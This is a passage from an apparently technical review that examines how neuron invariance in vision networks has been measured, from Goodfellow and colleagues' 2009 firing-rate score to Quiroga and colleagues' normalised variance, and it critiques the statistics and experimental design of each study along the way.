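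Ordinary inputs were patches drawn uniformly from these videos. For each of the patches that activated a neuron most strongly, the transformed versions were the patches at the same place in the frame from five frames before to five frames after. This gave 11 frames including the original, spanning about 83 milliseconds in each direction.

The method's main advantage is that it needs no formula for the transformation. A video camera can record an object turning in depth, which no operation on a flat photograph can reproduce because the turn brings hidden surfaces into view. The drawback is that nobody controls the size of the transformation. If the camera turned at 90 degrees a second, five frames would cover 7.5 degrees, but at half that speed they would cover less than 4. The paper doesn't report speeds, so its scores for different kinds of motion can't show which kind the neurons tolerate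 better.

### Whether the two tests agree

Goodfellow and colleagues compared the grating and video tests on 378 single-layer autoencoders trained with different settings. Networks that scored higher on grating phase also tended to score higher on the translation videos. They show this in a scatter plot but report no correlation coefficient. The scores themselves were far apart, with the plot's axis running to 100 for gratings and only to 25 for video.

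The results for grating orientation and the 2-D rotation videos matched less closely. The researchers attribute this to turning the camera by hand, which added small amounts of other motion. The difference in range may also matter, because the gratings turned through every orientation while the camera could turn only slightly in 83 milliseconds.

They also considered whether the rotation videos were actually testing translation, since a small patch far from the centre of a rotating picture mostly slides. They plotted the networks' scores on the two kinds of video against each other, saw no clear trend, and concluded that translation is a poor approximation of their rotation videos. This conclusion is reasonable, but a very noisy rotation test would also show no trend. The translation videos therefore have some independent support, the 2-D rotation videos have little, and the 3-D rotation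 videos have none, because gratings cannot be rotated in depth.

### Regularisation

The 378 autoencoders differed in two settings that limit what a network learns. Weight decay penalises large weights, and a sparsity penalty pushes each neuron's average activation towards a low target. Averaged over all its neurons, the network with neither penalty scored 25.88 on the video test, while the network with the best combination scored 32.41. These scores correspond to about 26 and 32 percent of frames.

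The highest scores lay along a curved ridge, where a stronger setting of one restraint was paired with a weaker setting of the other. Goodfellow and colleagues interpret this ridge as the region where an autoencoder must discard some information but can still extract meaningful patterns. Neurons in the highest-scoring networks resembled edge detectors. Unrestrained networks learned finely detailed weights and scored fairly well, while networks in which every neuron learned nearly the same function scored very low.

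It isn't clear which videos these two scores come from. They can't be for translation alone, because the plot of translation scores for the same 378 networks ends at 25.

### Depth in autoencoders

To study depth, Goodfellow and colleagues dropped the sparsity penalty and trained 73 networks of one to three layers, choosing the weight decay of each layer from seven values. For each depth, they picked the network with the best mean score and retrained it 100 times from different random starting weights, this time averaging over the top 20 percent of neurons.

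The mean score rose with depth, and the chance of a rise like this from random starting weights alone was below 10⁻⁶⁰. The probability is this small because the 100 copies at each depth had similar scores, not because the rise was large. Three layers gained less than 5 percentage points of frames over one, since each panel of the paper's plot spans only about 4.5 points. The deeper networks lost a little translation invariance and gained more invariance to 2-D and 3-D rotation.

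Part of this small gain may come from the search. A one-layer network has only seven possible settings, so at least 66 of the 73 networks were deeper, if each setting was trained once. The best of a larger group tends to score higher. Retraining removes the effect of lucky starting weights, but not the advantage of choosing from more settings. A strength of the comparison is that every layer of an autoencoder depends on the same 14-by-14 patch, so the deeper neurons did not benefit from seeing a larger area.

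Goodfellow and colleagues call the improvement "modest" in the paper's text and describe this as surprising. They make a stronger claim in the abstract on the conference website, where they write that deep autoencoders become invariant to increasingly complex transformations with depth and don't mention how small the effect was. *Studying Invariances of Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) summarises the 2009 result as invariance to translation and rotation increasing with depth, although the autoencoders' invariance to translation decreased slightly.

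### The scores for rotation in depth

The lowest score for 3-D rotation was probably under 9.1. This is a problem because a neuron that fires on all its chosen inputs should score at least about 9.1 when the original is among the 11 frames. Goodfellow and colleagues plot the autoencoders' scores without giving the numbers, but the axis for 3-D rotation runs from 6.5 to 11, and they aligned the panels so that the lowest score is at the same height in each. If the lowest score for 3-D rotation were above 9.1, more than half of every panel would be empty below its lowest point.

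If so, some of the inputs that were supposed to activate the neurons most did not make them fire at all. This could happen if the threshold came from patches of all the videos together but the strongest inputs came only from the 3-D rotation videos, since a neuron's best patch from those videos may fall below the threshold. It could also happen if the collection of strongest inputs was very large. A third possibility is that the count left out the original frame, contrary to the paper's definition, in which case there is no floor of 9.1. The paper doesn't say how large the collection was or how it was drawn, so it's impossible to tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

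### The convolutional deep belief network

The second network had two layers, and its scores rose much more from the first to the second:

| Test | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Rise in percentage points of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grating phase | 68.7 | 95.3 | 26.6 |
| Grating orientation | 52.3 | 77.8 | 25.5 |
| Translation video | 15.2 | 23.0 | 7.8 |
| 3-D rotation video | 10.7 | 19.3 | 8.6 |

Goodfellow and colleagues emphasise relative gains. The largest was 79.5 percent, for 3-D rotation, which they note is also the most complex transformation in the set. But a score can't exceed 100, so grating phase, which started at 68.7, could not have improved by more than 46 percent. The gratings gained about three times as much as the videos when gains are counted in inputs.

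The meaning of the 3-D rotation scores, 10.7 percent for the first layer and 19.3 percent for the second, also depends on whether the original frame was counted. If it was, and it always made the neuron fire, the first layer fired on just 1.8 percent of the other ten frames, close to the one percent expected by chance, and the second layer on 11 percent. The first layer then had almost no invariance to rotation in depth. If the original frame was not counted, the scores are the shares of rotated frames that made the neuron fire, so the first layer had some invariance and the second had less than twice as much.

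The gratings listed in the paper can't produce the score of 95.3 for phase. A neuron that fires at all 21 phases of its best grating has a global firing rate of at least 21/1,764, or 1.2 percent, and so a score of at most 84. A neuron whose global firing rate is held to one percent has to miss some phases and can reach about 89 at best. Goodfellow and colleagues must have used other gratings for this network or calculated the score in a way they don't describe. They also don't say what share of the neurons they averaged over.

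It is hard to tell how much of the rise is due to depth, because the second layer also has larger patches and another round of pooling. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that the design builds in invariance to small shifts, and they treat the high scores as a sign that their measure works.

Two of them, Saxe and Ng, later studied what a network's design can do without learning. *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Saxe, Koh and colleagues, 2011) analysed a neuron that applies one filter at every position of a patch, squares the results and adds them up. For a filter that wraps around the patch's edges, they proved that a grating at the filter's strongest frequency activates the neuron most, whatever the grating's phase. The proof excludes filters whose strongest component is uniform brightness. For a filter that stops at the edges, a grating is still nearly the best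 input.

The proof holds for any such filter, including one made of random numbers. The deep belief network pools differently and over smaller blocks, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Still, a high phase score is weak evidence of learned invariance without the same network's score before training, which the 2009 paper doesn't report.

### The missing link to classification

The grating and video tests measure how neurons respond to transformations that the tester selected. They can't show whether those responses help to classify images, and Goodfellow and colleagues did not measure classification accuracy to compare with the scores. They did try to score single neurons by mutual information, which is how much can be learned about an image's category from a neuron's activation, using the 101 object categories of Caltech 101, but none of their networks gave good results. They suspected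 that the algorithms of the time could not learn neurons selective for such categories from unlabelled natural images.

The features were still useful for classification despite that failure. Lee and colleagues trained a two-layer convolutional deep belief network on natural scenes, then trained a separate classifier on its activations for labelled Caltech 101 images. With 30 training images per category, the classifier reached 65.4 percent accuracy using both layers and 60.5 percent using only the first. Useful information about categories can apparently be spread over many neurons. The gain from the second layer is consistent with the idea that more invariant neurons help, but that layer also detects more complex patterns, such as corners and contours, which could explain the gain equally well.

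Saxe and colleagues came closer to a direct test. They compared untrained networks that used the same random filter at every position with untrained networks that used a different random filter at each position. Using different filters removes the source of the translation invariance. Sharing the filter raised accuracy by 3.8 percentage points on small images of toys and by 1.5 points on greyscale CIFAR-10. But according to their analysis, sharing the filter also makes the neurons selective for frequency, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from invariance.

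## Before-and-after comparisons of convolutional classifiers

Later researchers applied the 2009 score to networks that do classify images. Most proposed a change to a convolutional network's design, trained one network with the change and one without it, and reported the accuracy and invariance score of both. The networks are old, and small by present standards, but these comparisons are the main attempt to connect the 2009 score with accuracy.

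### Who reused the score

At least four studies besides Shang and colleagues' have used the measure since its publication, although Quiroga and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of only Shang and colleagues' use. Kanazawa, Sharma and Jacobs used it in *Locally Scale-Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks*, two years before Shang and colleagues. Shen, Tian and colleagues (2019) used it in *Patch Reordering* for a network that sorts parts of its feature maps, and largely the same group used it again in *Transform-Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification and Search* (2019). In *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, Purushwalkam and Gupta (2020) adapted it to compare a classifier trained with labels to networks trained without them.

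Some papers describe the 2009 test without using it. *Studying Invariances of Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* measures only the network's output, and Jang and colleagues built their own measure. The score appears to have dropped out of use for comparing designs after 2020, with no clear sign of a return in 2025 or 2026. Newer work on single units takes other approaches. For example, *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) generates very different images that keep a unit active, so researchers don't have to choose the transformations in advance.

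### One filter at several sizes

A filter in an ordinary convolutional layer can find its pattern anywhere in the image, but only at about one size. To detect the same pattern at three sizes, the network has to learn three filters. Kanazawa and colleagues designed a layer in which one filter covers several sizes. The layer makes six copies of its input, resized by factors from about 0.6 to 2, and applies the same filter to each. It then resizes the six feature maps to a common size and keeps the largest value at each position:

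$$h = \sigma\Big(\max_{i}\; T_i^{-1}\big(W * T_i(x) + b\big)\Big).$$

Here Tᵢ resizes the input x by the i-th factor, W and b are the filter's weights and bias, and σ is the activation function. If the filter matches a corner 8 pixels wide, it can also detect one 4 pixels wide, because that corner is 8 pixels wide in the double-size copy. The design adds no weights, but the six copies together require about ten times as many filter computations.

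Kanazawa and colleagues tested the design on handwritten digits, scaling each training and test digit by a random factor between 0.3 and 1. After training on 10,000 digits, the ordinary network misclassified 3.48 percent of the test digits and the scale-invariant network 3.13 percent, averaged over six splits of the data. In a harder test, the training digits had scale factors clustered around 1, and each test set had a single scale factor between 0.4 and 1.6. The new design reduced the error by 25 percent on average, by 20 percent at the smallest size and by 47 percent at the largest.

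For the invariance score, they used the ten sizes from 0.3 to 1.2 and averaged the best 20 percent of neurons in each layer. They plotted the scores by layer but did not give the values, and reported that the new network's features were more invariant to scale.

Much of this difference follows from the design. When a pattern is the same size as the filter, the resized copies cover versions of it from about 0.5 to 1.6 times that size, a range that includes eight of the ten test sizes. The higher score therefore confirms that the layer works as intended, but doesn't show how much invariance the network learned.

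The benefit was much smaller on photographs. In *Transform-Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks*, Shen and colleagues put the scale-invariant layers into AlexNet and tested it on ImageNet photographs resized by random factors between 0.7 and 1.5. Accuracy rose from 53.3 to 53.8 percent on the resized photographs and from 57.1 to 57.3 percent on the originals. The range of sizes was narrower than in the digit experiments, which may partly explain the smaller benefit.

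### Sorting the blocks of a feature map

When an object moves in the image, the responses to it move across the feature map, which changes the input to a fully connected layer. Shen and colleagues tried to prevent this by sorting the map before it reaches that layer. Their module divides the map into blocks and sums the absolute or squared activations in each block to get its "energy". It then rearranges the blocks from highest to lowest energy, starting at the top left.

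Take a map of four blocks, with an object that fills two of them:

| | Block energies before sorting | Block energies after sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Object at the top | 9, 4, 0, 0 | 9, 4, 0, 0 |
| Object moved down one block | 0, 0, 9, 4 | 9, 4, 0, 0 |

The next layer receives exactly the same input in both cases only when the object moves by whole blocks, because sorting doesn't change where a feature lies within its block. Sorting also doesn't undo a rotation of the pattern inside a block. For ImageNet, Shen and colleagues sorted the fifth layer of AlexNet in two stages, first by quarters of the map and then by quarters of each quarter, so the smallest blocks were about a quarter as wide as the map. The test shifts were at most a fifth of the image, so few of them could have moved a feature by exactly one block.

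The networks were trained on ordinary photographs and tested on photographs rotated by up to 45 degrees or shifted by up to 20 percent. The table gives the percentage of photographs for which each network's first choice was correct. It includes a spatial transformer, a rival design in which a small extra network adjusts the image's position and shape before classification.

| Network | Original | Rotated | Loss from rotation | Shifted | Loss from shift |
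|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AlexNet | 57.1 | 36.6 | 20.5 | 46.5 | 10.6 |
| With spatial transformer | 59.1 | 37.3 | 21.8 | 51.4 | 7.7 |
| With patch reordering | 60.4 | 40.7 | 19.7 | 54.9 | 5.5 |

Patch reordering raised accuracy by 4.1 points on rotated photographs and by 3.3 points on the originals. The drop in accuracy caused by rotation therefore shrank by only 0.8 points, so the network became hardly more robust to rotation. It became more robust to shifts, where the drop shrank by about half.

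The ordinary network may also have had less training. Its accuracies are identical to those in *Transform-Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks*, which describes training for 450,000 steps. The patch-reordering network trained for 700,000. If Shen and colleagues reported the same training run of the ordinary network in both papers, longer training could account for some of the improvement.

For the invariance score, they rotated the photographs from −45 to 45 degrees in steps of 9 and shifted them by up to 20 percent in steps of 4. They again averaged the scores of the best 20 percent of neurons. The paper plots the scores by layer without giving the values, and reports a significant improvement in the layers after the sorting step. The improvement should appear there, because sorting can't directly stabilise neurons that come before it. When they moved the sorting to early layers, accuracy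 dropped sharply. They attribute this to sorting breaking up neighbouring edges and corners that the next layer has to combine.

### Keeping both signs of a filter's output

Shang and colleagues did not set out to build a network that tolerates a particular transformation. They noticed that many filters in AlexNet's first layer come in pairs with nearly opposite weights. A ReLU discards negative outputs, so the network apparently learns one filter for a light-to-dark edge and another for a dark-to-light one. Their concatenated ReLU (CReLU) makes the second filter unnecessary by passing on two numbers for each output z:

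$$\mathrm{CReLU}(z) = \big(\max(z, 0),\ \max(-z, 0)\big).$$

An output of 4 becomes 4 and 0, and an output of −4 becomes 0 and 4.

To score the CIFAR networks, they flipped images horizontally, rotated them by 15 degrees and shifted them by 3 pixels. For ImageNet they replaced the shifts with crops from the four corners. The CReLU networks scored consistently higher than the ReLU networks on all three image collections. (They say that they used all 50,000 CIFAR test images, but CIFAR has 10,000 test images and 50,000 training images, so they may have scored the networks on images from training.)

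Shang and colleagues again give their scores only as plots. The scores tended to rise with depth, but not steadily. On CIFAR they jumped after the max-pooling layers, and Shang and colleagues say pooling makes the features invariant to shifts. Part of the jump may come from their rule that a filter must fire at the same place on the map for both images. This rule gets easier to satisfy with depth, because a 3-pixel shift moves a feature by three positions in the first two layers, about one and a half after the first pooling layer, and less than one after the second.

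On ImageNet, the ReLU network's scores peaked at layers 1, 4 and 7. Shang and colleagues used this to design a network with CReLU in those three layers and half as many filters there. This is the only one of the five studies in which the score guided a design decision. The new network had an error of 35.7 percent when predictions were averaged over ten crops of each image, the lowest of all their ImageNet networks. With a single central crop, however, its error was 40.45 percent, higher than the 39.82 percent of a network with CReLU in the first four layers. They also trained the networks with halved filters by a different method and for more passes through the data, so the choice of layers may not explain the result.

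The accuracy figures for CReLU can't show whether it makes a classifier robust, because they come only from untransformed images. Replacing ReLU with CReLU throughout the network lowered the error on CIFAR-100 from 36.3 to 31.5 percent. On ImageNet, replacing it in the first seven layers, the version scored for invariance, lowered the error with a central crop from 41.8 to 40.0 percent.

### How the later scores differ from the original

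The five studies calculated the score in different ways:

| Study | Images transformed | Firing rule | Neurons averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues | Each neuron's strongest | Beyond the neuron's 1 percent threshold, high or low | All, or the best 20 percent, in the deepest layer |
| Kanazawa and colleagues | Each neuron's strongest | Above the 1 percent threshold | Best 20 percent in each layer |
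| Shen and colleagues, both papers | Not stated clearly | Above the 1 percent threshold | Best 20 percent in each layer |
| Shang and colleagues | Any test image | Above the 1 percent threshold at the same place on the map, using absolute values for CReLU | All filters in each layer |
| Purushwalkam and Gupta | All images of a category | Above a threshold set by the category's size | Best 10 or 25 |

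The absolute value matters most, because Shang and colleagues used it for the CReLU networks but not for the ReLU networks. Suppose a first-layer filter responds to stripes that repeat every 6 pixels. A shift of 3 pixels swaps the light and dark stripes and reverses the sign of the filter's output:

| | Filter output | ReLU neuron | Two CReLU neurons | Absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original stripes | 4 | 4 | 4 and 0 | 4 |
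| Shifted by 3 pixels | −4 | 0 | 0 and 4 | 4 |

The same filter passes the test in a CReLU network but fails it in a ReLU network. Yet neither of its two CReLU neurons keeps its value, and the next layer never receives the absolute value as a single number. The higher scores therefore don't establish that individual neurons are more invariant in CReLU networks.

Shang and colleagues also trained networks that pass on only the absolute value of the response, which makes each neuron invariant to this reversal. With absolute values in the first seven layers, the error on ImageNet was 42.4 percent, compared with 41.8 percent for the ReLU network and 40.0 percent for the CReLU network. Keeping the sign of the response was therefore more useful on ImageNet than making neurons invariant to it, but on CIFAR-10 one absolute-value network did slightly better than its CReLU counterpart.

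The formula in the patch-reordering paper also has a vertical bar that could mean an absolute value, but the bars don't pair up. The group's other paper gives the same formula without an absolute value, so the bar is probably a misprint. An absolute value would make no difference after a ReLU.

A more serious uncertainty is which images Shen and colleagues transformed. In both papers, they describe transforming the 50,000 validation photographs but don't mention keeping only the ones that activated each neuron most strongly. If they used all the photographs, the score would not measure invariance, because a neuron that fired on one percent of the originals and one percent of the transformed versions would score 1 even if it fired on exactly the same photographs each time. They refer readers to the 2009 paper for details, so they may have followed the original procedure and described it loosely.

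Shang and colleagues also built transformed versions of every test image. They require the filter to fire on both the original and the transformed image, so their score still measures whether a response survives the transformation. The score includes images whose responses barely exceed the threshold, which makes it stricter than a test on only the images with the strongest responses. They don't make clear whether they divided by all images or only by those that made the filter fire. This choice changes every score by the same factor of 100, so it doesn't affect which network scores higher.

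Purushwalkam and Gupta changed the threshold to fit the categories. With 12 equally common categories, for example, each neuron fires on one twelfth of the images. This removes the mismatch between a fixed one percent and the size of a category. But a neuron now gets a perfect score for a category only if it fires on every version of every image in that category. A neuron that detects dogs' noses perfectly, at any angle, would score lower for each dog photographed from behind.

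Their results also show that an average over the best neurons can hide lower scores among the rest. On changes of viewpoint, the best 10 neurons in MoCo v2, a network that learned without labels by matching altered copies of the same image, reached 85.2 percent of the maximum score, and the best 25 reached 75.1 percent. The neurons ranked 11 to 25 must therefore have averaged about 68 percent, and a network of this type normally has 2,048 neurons in its last hidden layer. Even an average over the best 20 percent leaves out more than 3,000 of the 4,096 neurons in each large fully connected layer of AlexNet. Those neurons could become less invariant without lowering the score, and some could be specialised for rotated or shifted images, which is the other explanation of a robust classifier.

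### Whether invariance explains the accuracy

If invariant neurons make a classifier robust, a design that raises their invariance score should also raise accuracy on transformed images. This happened in both Shen papers and in the digit experiments. But the same pattern would appear if the design improved invariance and accuracy separately.

Shen and colleagues themselves describe how patch reordering could do this. Suppose a feature with activations x moves from position a to position b, and a fully connected neuron is to give the same output for any x. Its weights must then satisfy

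$$w_a \cdot x = w_b \cdot x \quad \text{for every } x,$$

which is possible only if the weights at a and b are equal. A network that learns invariance this way fills its first fully connected layer with near-duplicate weights. Shen and colleagues found fewer near-duplicates after patch reordering, and they argue that the network can use the freed weights to learn what objects look like. This would explain why accuracy also rose on photographs that nobody had rotated or shifted.

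The scale-invariant network also beat the ordinary one even on digits of the average training size. Its lead shrank when both networks had more feature maps. Kanazawa and colleagues suggest that an ordinary network with enough maps can learn a separate detector for each size, which would make up at least part of the difference. They didn't report invariance scores for the wider networks, so we don't know whether the wider ordinary network narrowed the gap without becoming more invariant.

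There are also few comparisons. When two networks differ in both score and accuracy, the one with the higher score could easily be the more accurate one by chance, so one matching pair is weak evidence. In all five studies, the researchers' proposed method scored higher (for Purushwalkam and Gupta, this was a way of training on video). Researchers whose new method scored lower would have had little reason to publish the score.

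The strongest of these comparisons is in *Transform-Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks*. Shen and colleagues randomly rotated, resized and shifted the feature maps during training, then removed this step for testing. The tested network had the same architecture as AlexNet, so any difference in the score had to come from the weights. The paper reports higher scores for the network trained this way, again only in a plot. With random shifts in three layers, accuracy on shifted photographs rose from 46.5 to 51.3 percent, while accuracy on the originals rose only from 57.1 to 57.5 percent. Most of this gain is therefore robustness to shifts, unlike the gain from patch reordering on rotated photographs.

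Shen and colleagues also trained an ordinary AlexNet on randomly shifted photographs, a simpler way to expose a network to shifts. Its accuracy fell 6.3 points, from 56.3 percent on the originals to 50.0 percent on shifted photographs, almost the same as the new network's loss of 6.2 points. The paper plots invariance scores for only the new network and the AlexNet trained without shifts, so readers cannot check whether the two equally robust networks have equally invariant neurons.

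## Experiments that test the measures themselves

The comparisons so far depend on the assumption that the 2009 score measures invariance. This is hard to check because nobody knows the true invariance of a neuron in a trained network. Quiroga and colleagues checked it indirectly by training networks on images transformed in more and more ways, which they assumed would make the networks more invariant. They then looked at whether each measure showed an increase in invariance. Their own measure did, but the 2009 score did not. If they are right, the score is poor evidence about any of the designs in the last section. However, the version of the score they describe differs from the original in ways that could explain its failure.

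### Dividing one variance by another

Quiroga and colleagues call their measure normalised variance. It has no threshold. For each neuron, the tester fills in a table with one row per image and one column per transformation:

| | Upright | Rotated by 10 degrees | Rotated by 20 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Image 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The variance along a row measures how much the rotations change the response to one image. The first row has an average of 8, and its values differ from that average by 1, 0 and −1. Squaring these differences, adding them and dividing by one less than the number of values gives a variance of 1. The second row also has a variance of 1, so the transformation variance, which is the average of the row variances, is 1.

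The variance down a column measures how much the response differs between images. The three columns have variances of 32, 18 and 8, and their average, the sample variance, is 19.3. Normalised variance is the ratio:

$$\mathrm{NV} = \frac{\text{transformation variance}}{\text{sample variance}} = \frac{1}{19.3} \approx 0.05.$$

A perfectly invariant neuron has a normalised variance of 0, so low values mean high invariance. A neuron that responds at random to every picture varies as much along the rows as down the columns, so its normalised variance is about 1. Quiroga and colleagues treat anything below 1 as approximately invariant, but they say there is no proper theory for interpreting values between 0 and 1.

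Dividing by the sample variance cancels the neuron's arbitrary scale. If a neuron is constant, both variances are zero, and Quiroga and colleagues set the ratio to 1 so that the neuron doesn't count as invariant. If only the sample variance is zero, they set the ratio to infinity. This can happen at the edge of handwritten digit images, where the background is always black until a shift moves part of a digit there.

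### The analysis-of-variance test

Quiroga and colleagues also tried one-way analysis of variance (ANOVA) on the same table. This standard statistical test checks whether several groups have the same average. Each column is a group, and the test labels a neuron as not invariant if the column averages differ by more than chance would explain. It rejected invariance for almost every neuron, and they concluded that it is too sensitive to be useful.

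The test is this sensitive because it uses so much data. Each test set contains 10,000 images, so 25 transformations give 250,000 activations per neuron. Because the researchers tested many neurons at once, they applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. (They give the level as 0.99, presumably meaning 0.01.) Even so, in a network with 100,000 neurons, a neuron has about an even chance of failing the test if the transformation accounts for 0.02 percent of the variance in its activation. Few neurons could vary so little, since rotating an image blurs it slightly and changes its corners.

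The test can also miss real changes, because equal averages don't imply invariance. If a neuron's activation goes from 9 to 1 when one image is rotated and from 1 to 9 when another is, the average is 5 both before and after rotation. The test therefore finds no effect, even though both activations changed by 8.

### Training with more and more transformations

For the main experiment, Quiroga and colleagues used a small network of convolutional, max-pooling and fully connected layers. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They used three types of transformation in separate experiments, with 25 versions of each image in the full sets:

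| Type | Versions of each image, including the original |
|---|---|
| Rotation | 25 angles |
| Change of size | Factors from 0.5 to 1.25, applied to the width, the height or both |
| Shift | 5, 10 or 15 percent of the image, in eight directions |

For each type, they trained one network on ordinary images and others on progressively larger sets of transformations. They then measured every network with the largest set. All the networks classified more than 95 percent of the digits and 75 percent of the CIFAR-10 images correctly.

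Normalised variance fell as the training transformations became more extensive, so the measured invariance rose. Most of the change was in the fully connected layers, with occasional smaller changes in the last convolutional layers. The version of the 2009 score used in these experiments showed no such pattern, and in many cases it was lower for networks trained with transformed images.

This experiment tests the measures fairly only if training on transformed images makes single neurons more invariant. But that is one of the two explanations of a robust classifier that the measures are supposed to help decide between. The network might instead develop separate neurons for upright and rotated digits, in which case a correct measure of single neurons should show little change before the final layers. Quiroga and colleagues partly allow for this, since they expect more invariance in the activations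 "or at the very least" in the output layer. Failure to show more invariance in the output layer is therefore stronger evidence against a measure than the same failure in the middle of the network.

An earlier comparison shows how small the change can be. Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues, in *Measuring (in)variances in Convolutional Networks*, trained four types of network with and without random rotations through the full circle, and averaged normalised variance over each whole network:

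| Network | Digits, trained without rotation | Digits, trained with rotation | CIFAR-10, trained without rotation | CIFAR-10, trained with rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Simple | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| ResNet | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| VGG | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.50 |

Training with rotation lowered the value in all eight comparisons. For the ResNet on digits, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.70, even though the rotation-trained networks reached about 99 percent accuracy on digits. The researchers suggest that such large networks have more complex representations than digits require. Specialised neurons, or a change limited to the last few of the network's many layers, would also produce this result.

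### Whether the 2009 score really failed

Goodfellow and colleagues calculate the local firing rate from the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly. The formula that Quiroga and colleagues print for the same quantity averages over every image in the dataset. Take 1,000 images and three neurons, each of which fires on 10 of the originals:

| Which rotated images make the neuron fire | Score from the 10 strongest images | Score from all images |
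|---|---|---|
| The same 10, at every angle | 100 | 1 |
| A different random 10 at each angle | about 1 | 1 |
| A different random 20 at each angle | about 2 | 2 |

The score computed from all images does not account for which images make the neuron fire, so the invariant neuron scores the same as one erratic neuron and worse than the other. Shen and colleagues' scores may have the same problem.

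Training on rotated digits could even appear to reduce invariance. Suppose the neurons in a network trained on upright digits fire twice as often on rotated digits as on upright ones, and so score 2. Training on rotated digits should make the two rates more alike, which would lower the score towards 1.

The paper may misstate the formula that the researchers ran. The documentation for their software library, tmeasures, lists a module for the Goodfellow measure but doesn't describe how it chooses the images. The reported failure is therefore strong evidence against the printed formula but much weaker evidence against the original score.

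The threshold differs as well, and here the paper is explicit about the change. To save memory, Quiroga and colleagues assumed that each neuron's activations follow a normal distribution and worked out the threshold from that. (Their formula sets the probability of falling below the threshold to 0.01, which would make the neuron fire on 99 percent of images. They presumably meant the probability of exceeding it.) In a normal distribution, one percent of values lie more than 2.33 standard deviations above the average. Activations often have a longer upper tail. If they follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its average μ, the threshold is 3.33μ and the share of images above it is

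$$e^{-3.33} \approx 0.036,$$

so the neuron fires on 3.6 percent of images instead of 1 percent. The highest possible score then falls from 100 to 28. Neurons with differently shaped distributions get different ceilings, and training on transformed images may change the shape.

Both changes matter in the output layer, the only layer where a robust classifier must be more invariant. This layer has one neuron per category, with an output between 0 and 1. If a network classifies ten equally common categories correctly and confidently, each of these neurons outputs nearly 1 on a tenth of the images and nearly 0 on the rest. Its average output is about 0.1 and the standard deviation is about 0.3, so the normal approximation gives a threshold of about 0.8, and the neuron fires on its whole category. If the network classifies rotated images equally well, the neuron still fires on a tenth of them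 and scores 1 by the printed formula. But if another network confidently assigns every rotated image to a random category, its output neurons also fire on a tenth of the rotated images and score 1.

The original procedure would not work well in this layer either, because one percent of the images is only a tenth of a category. All the images in the category have outputs close to 1, so a drop from 0.9999 to 0.999 could count as a failure.

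### The comparison before and after ELU

Quiroga and colleagues give another reason to distrust the 2009 score. Their network uses the exponential linear unit (ELU), an activation function that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces a negative number x with

$$e^x - 1.$$

The convolutional layers scored as less invariant than the ELU outputs that follow them. Quiroga and colleagues prove that ELU never increases the variance of its input, and they take this difference as a sign that the measure may be poor.

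An exact percentile threshold would have given identical scores before and after ELU, because ELU is strictly increasing and so preserves the order of activations. The same images would make up the top one percent, and the same transformed versions would exceed the threshold. The difference the researchers saw must therefore come from their approximate threshold. For example, if a neuron's activations follow a standard normal distribution before ELU, one percent of them exceed the approximate threshold. ELU compresses the negative values, which raises the mean to 0.16 and lowers the standard deviation to 0.79. The threshold becomes 1.99, and 2.3 percent of activations exceed it.

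The inference is also odd even if lower variance does mean more invariance. ELU outputs should then score as at least as invariant as their inputs, and they did.

The proof also doesn't cover normalised variance, because ELU can shrink the differences between images more than the differences between transformations. For example, a neuron whose value is 3 for one image, 1 for its rotated version, and −5 for both versions of another image has a normalised variance of 0.04. ELU turns −5 into −0.99 and leaves 3 and 1 unchanged, which brings the values for the two images much closer together and raises normalised variance to 0.20. In the simple network of *Measuring (in)variances in Convolutional Networks*, normalised variance was always higher after the activation function than in the convolutional layer before it, so by the paper's own measure these functions made the neurons less invariant.

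### What normalised variance leaves unclear

Normalised variance includes every image, whereas a top-activation test concentrates on the ones that contain the neuron's feature. An image that leaves a neuron silent in every version does no harm. It adds nothing to the transformation variance, and the contrast between it and the images that activate the neuron increases the sample variance. The trouble comes from neurons that respond weakly and irregularly to images without their feature. Consider two nose detectors in a collection where one percent of the images show noses:

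| | Noses | Other images | Normalised variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 10 in every version | 0 or 1 at random | 0.22 |
| Neuron B | 10 in half the versions, 3 in the rest | 0 in every version | 0.23 |

Neuron A's response to noses is perfectly invariant, while neuron B loses most of its response in half the versions. They get nearly the same value because neuron A's response varies slightly on 99 percent of the images.

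The result also depends on how varied the images are. If the second image in the first table of this section is replaced with one that gives responses of 7, 8 and 9, normalised variance rises from 0.05 to 0.75. The neuron's responses vary along each row by exactly the same amount as before, but the two images are now alike on average.

The same thing happens with real images. When Quiroga and colleagues computed normalised variance separately within each category and averaged the results, the value for the rotation-trained ResNet on digits rose from 0.70 to 0.97. They conclude that the network learns a different invariant representation for each category. But images of one digit resemble each other more than images of ten digits do, so the sample variance would be smaller even if the network treated every category alike. A researcher therefore can't compare normalised variance across datasets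 without allowing for differences in image diversity, and can't tell from a low value whether the neuron's response varies little under transformation or the images are diverse.

Quiroga and colleagues measure variance separately at each position, so a response that moves with the object counts as change. This may partly explain why training with rotations and shifts mainly affected the fully connected layers, where neurons have no position.

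Quiroga and colleagues also checked whether the measure gives consistent results. It needs little data, since with 24 images and 24 transformations it came within 10.6 percent of its value for 2,304 of each. They then trained 30 copies of each network from different random starting weights, and the layer averages were nearly the same in all of them. An Anderson–Darling test appears to contradict this. It calculates how surprising the data would be if all 30 copies had the same distribution of values in a layer, and almost all of its p-values were below 0.1 percent. Such low p-values are evidence that the distributions differ, although Quiroga and colleagues read them as agreement. With thousands of neurons per layer, the differences could still be too small to matter, as they could in the ANOVA test.

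Layer averages were also nearly the same across untrained networks with random weights, so they depend partly on the architecture and the images, not only on what a network has learned.

### Maps between whole layers

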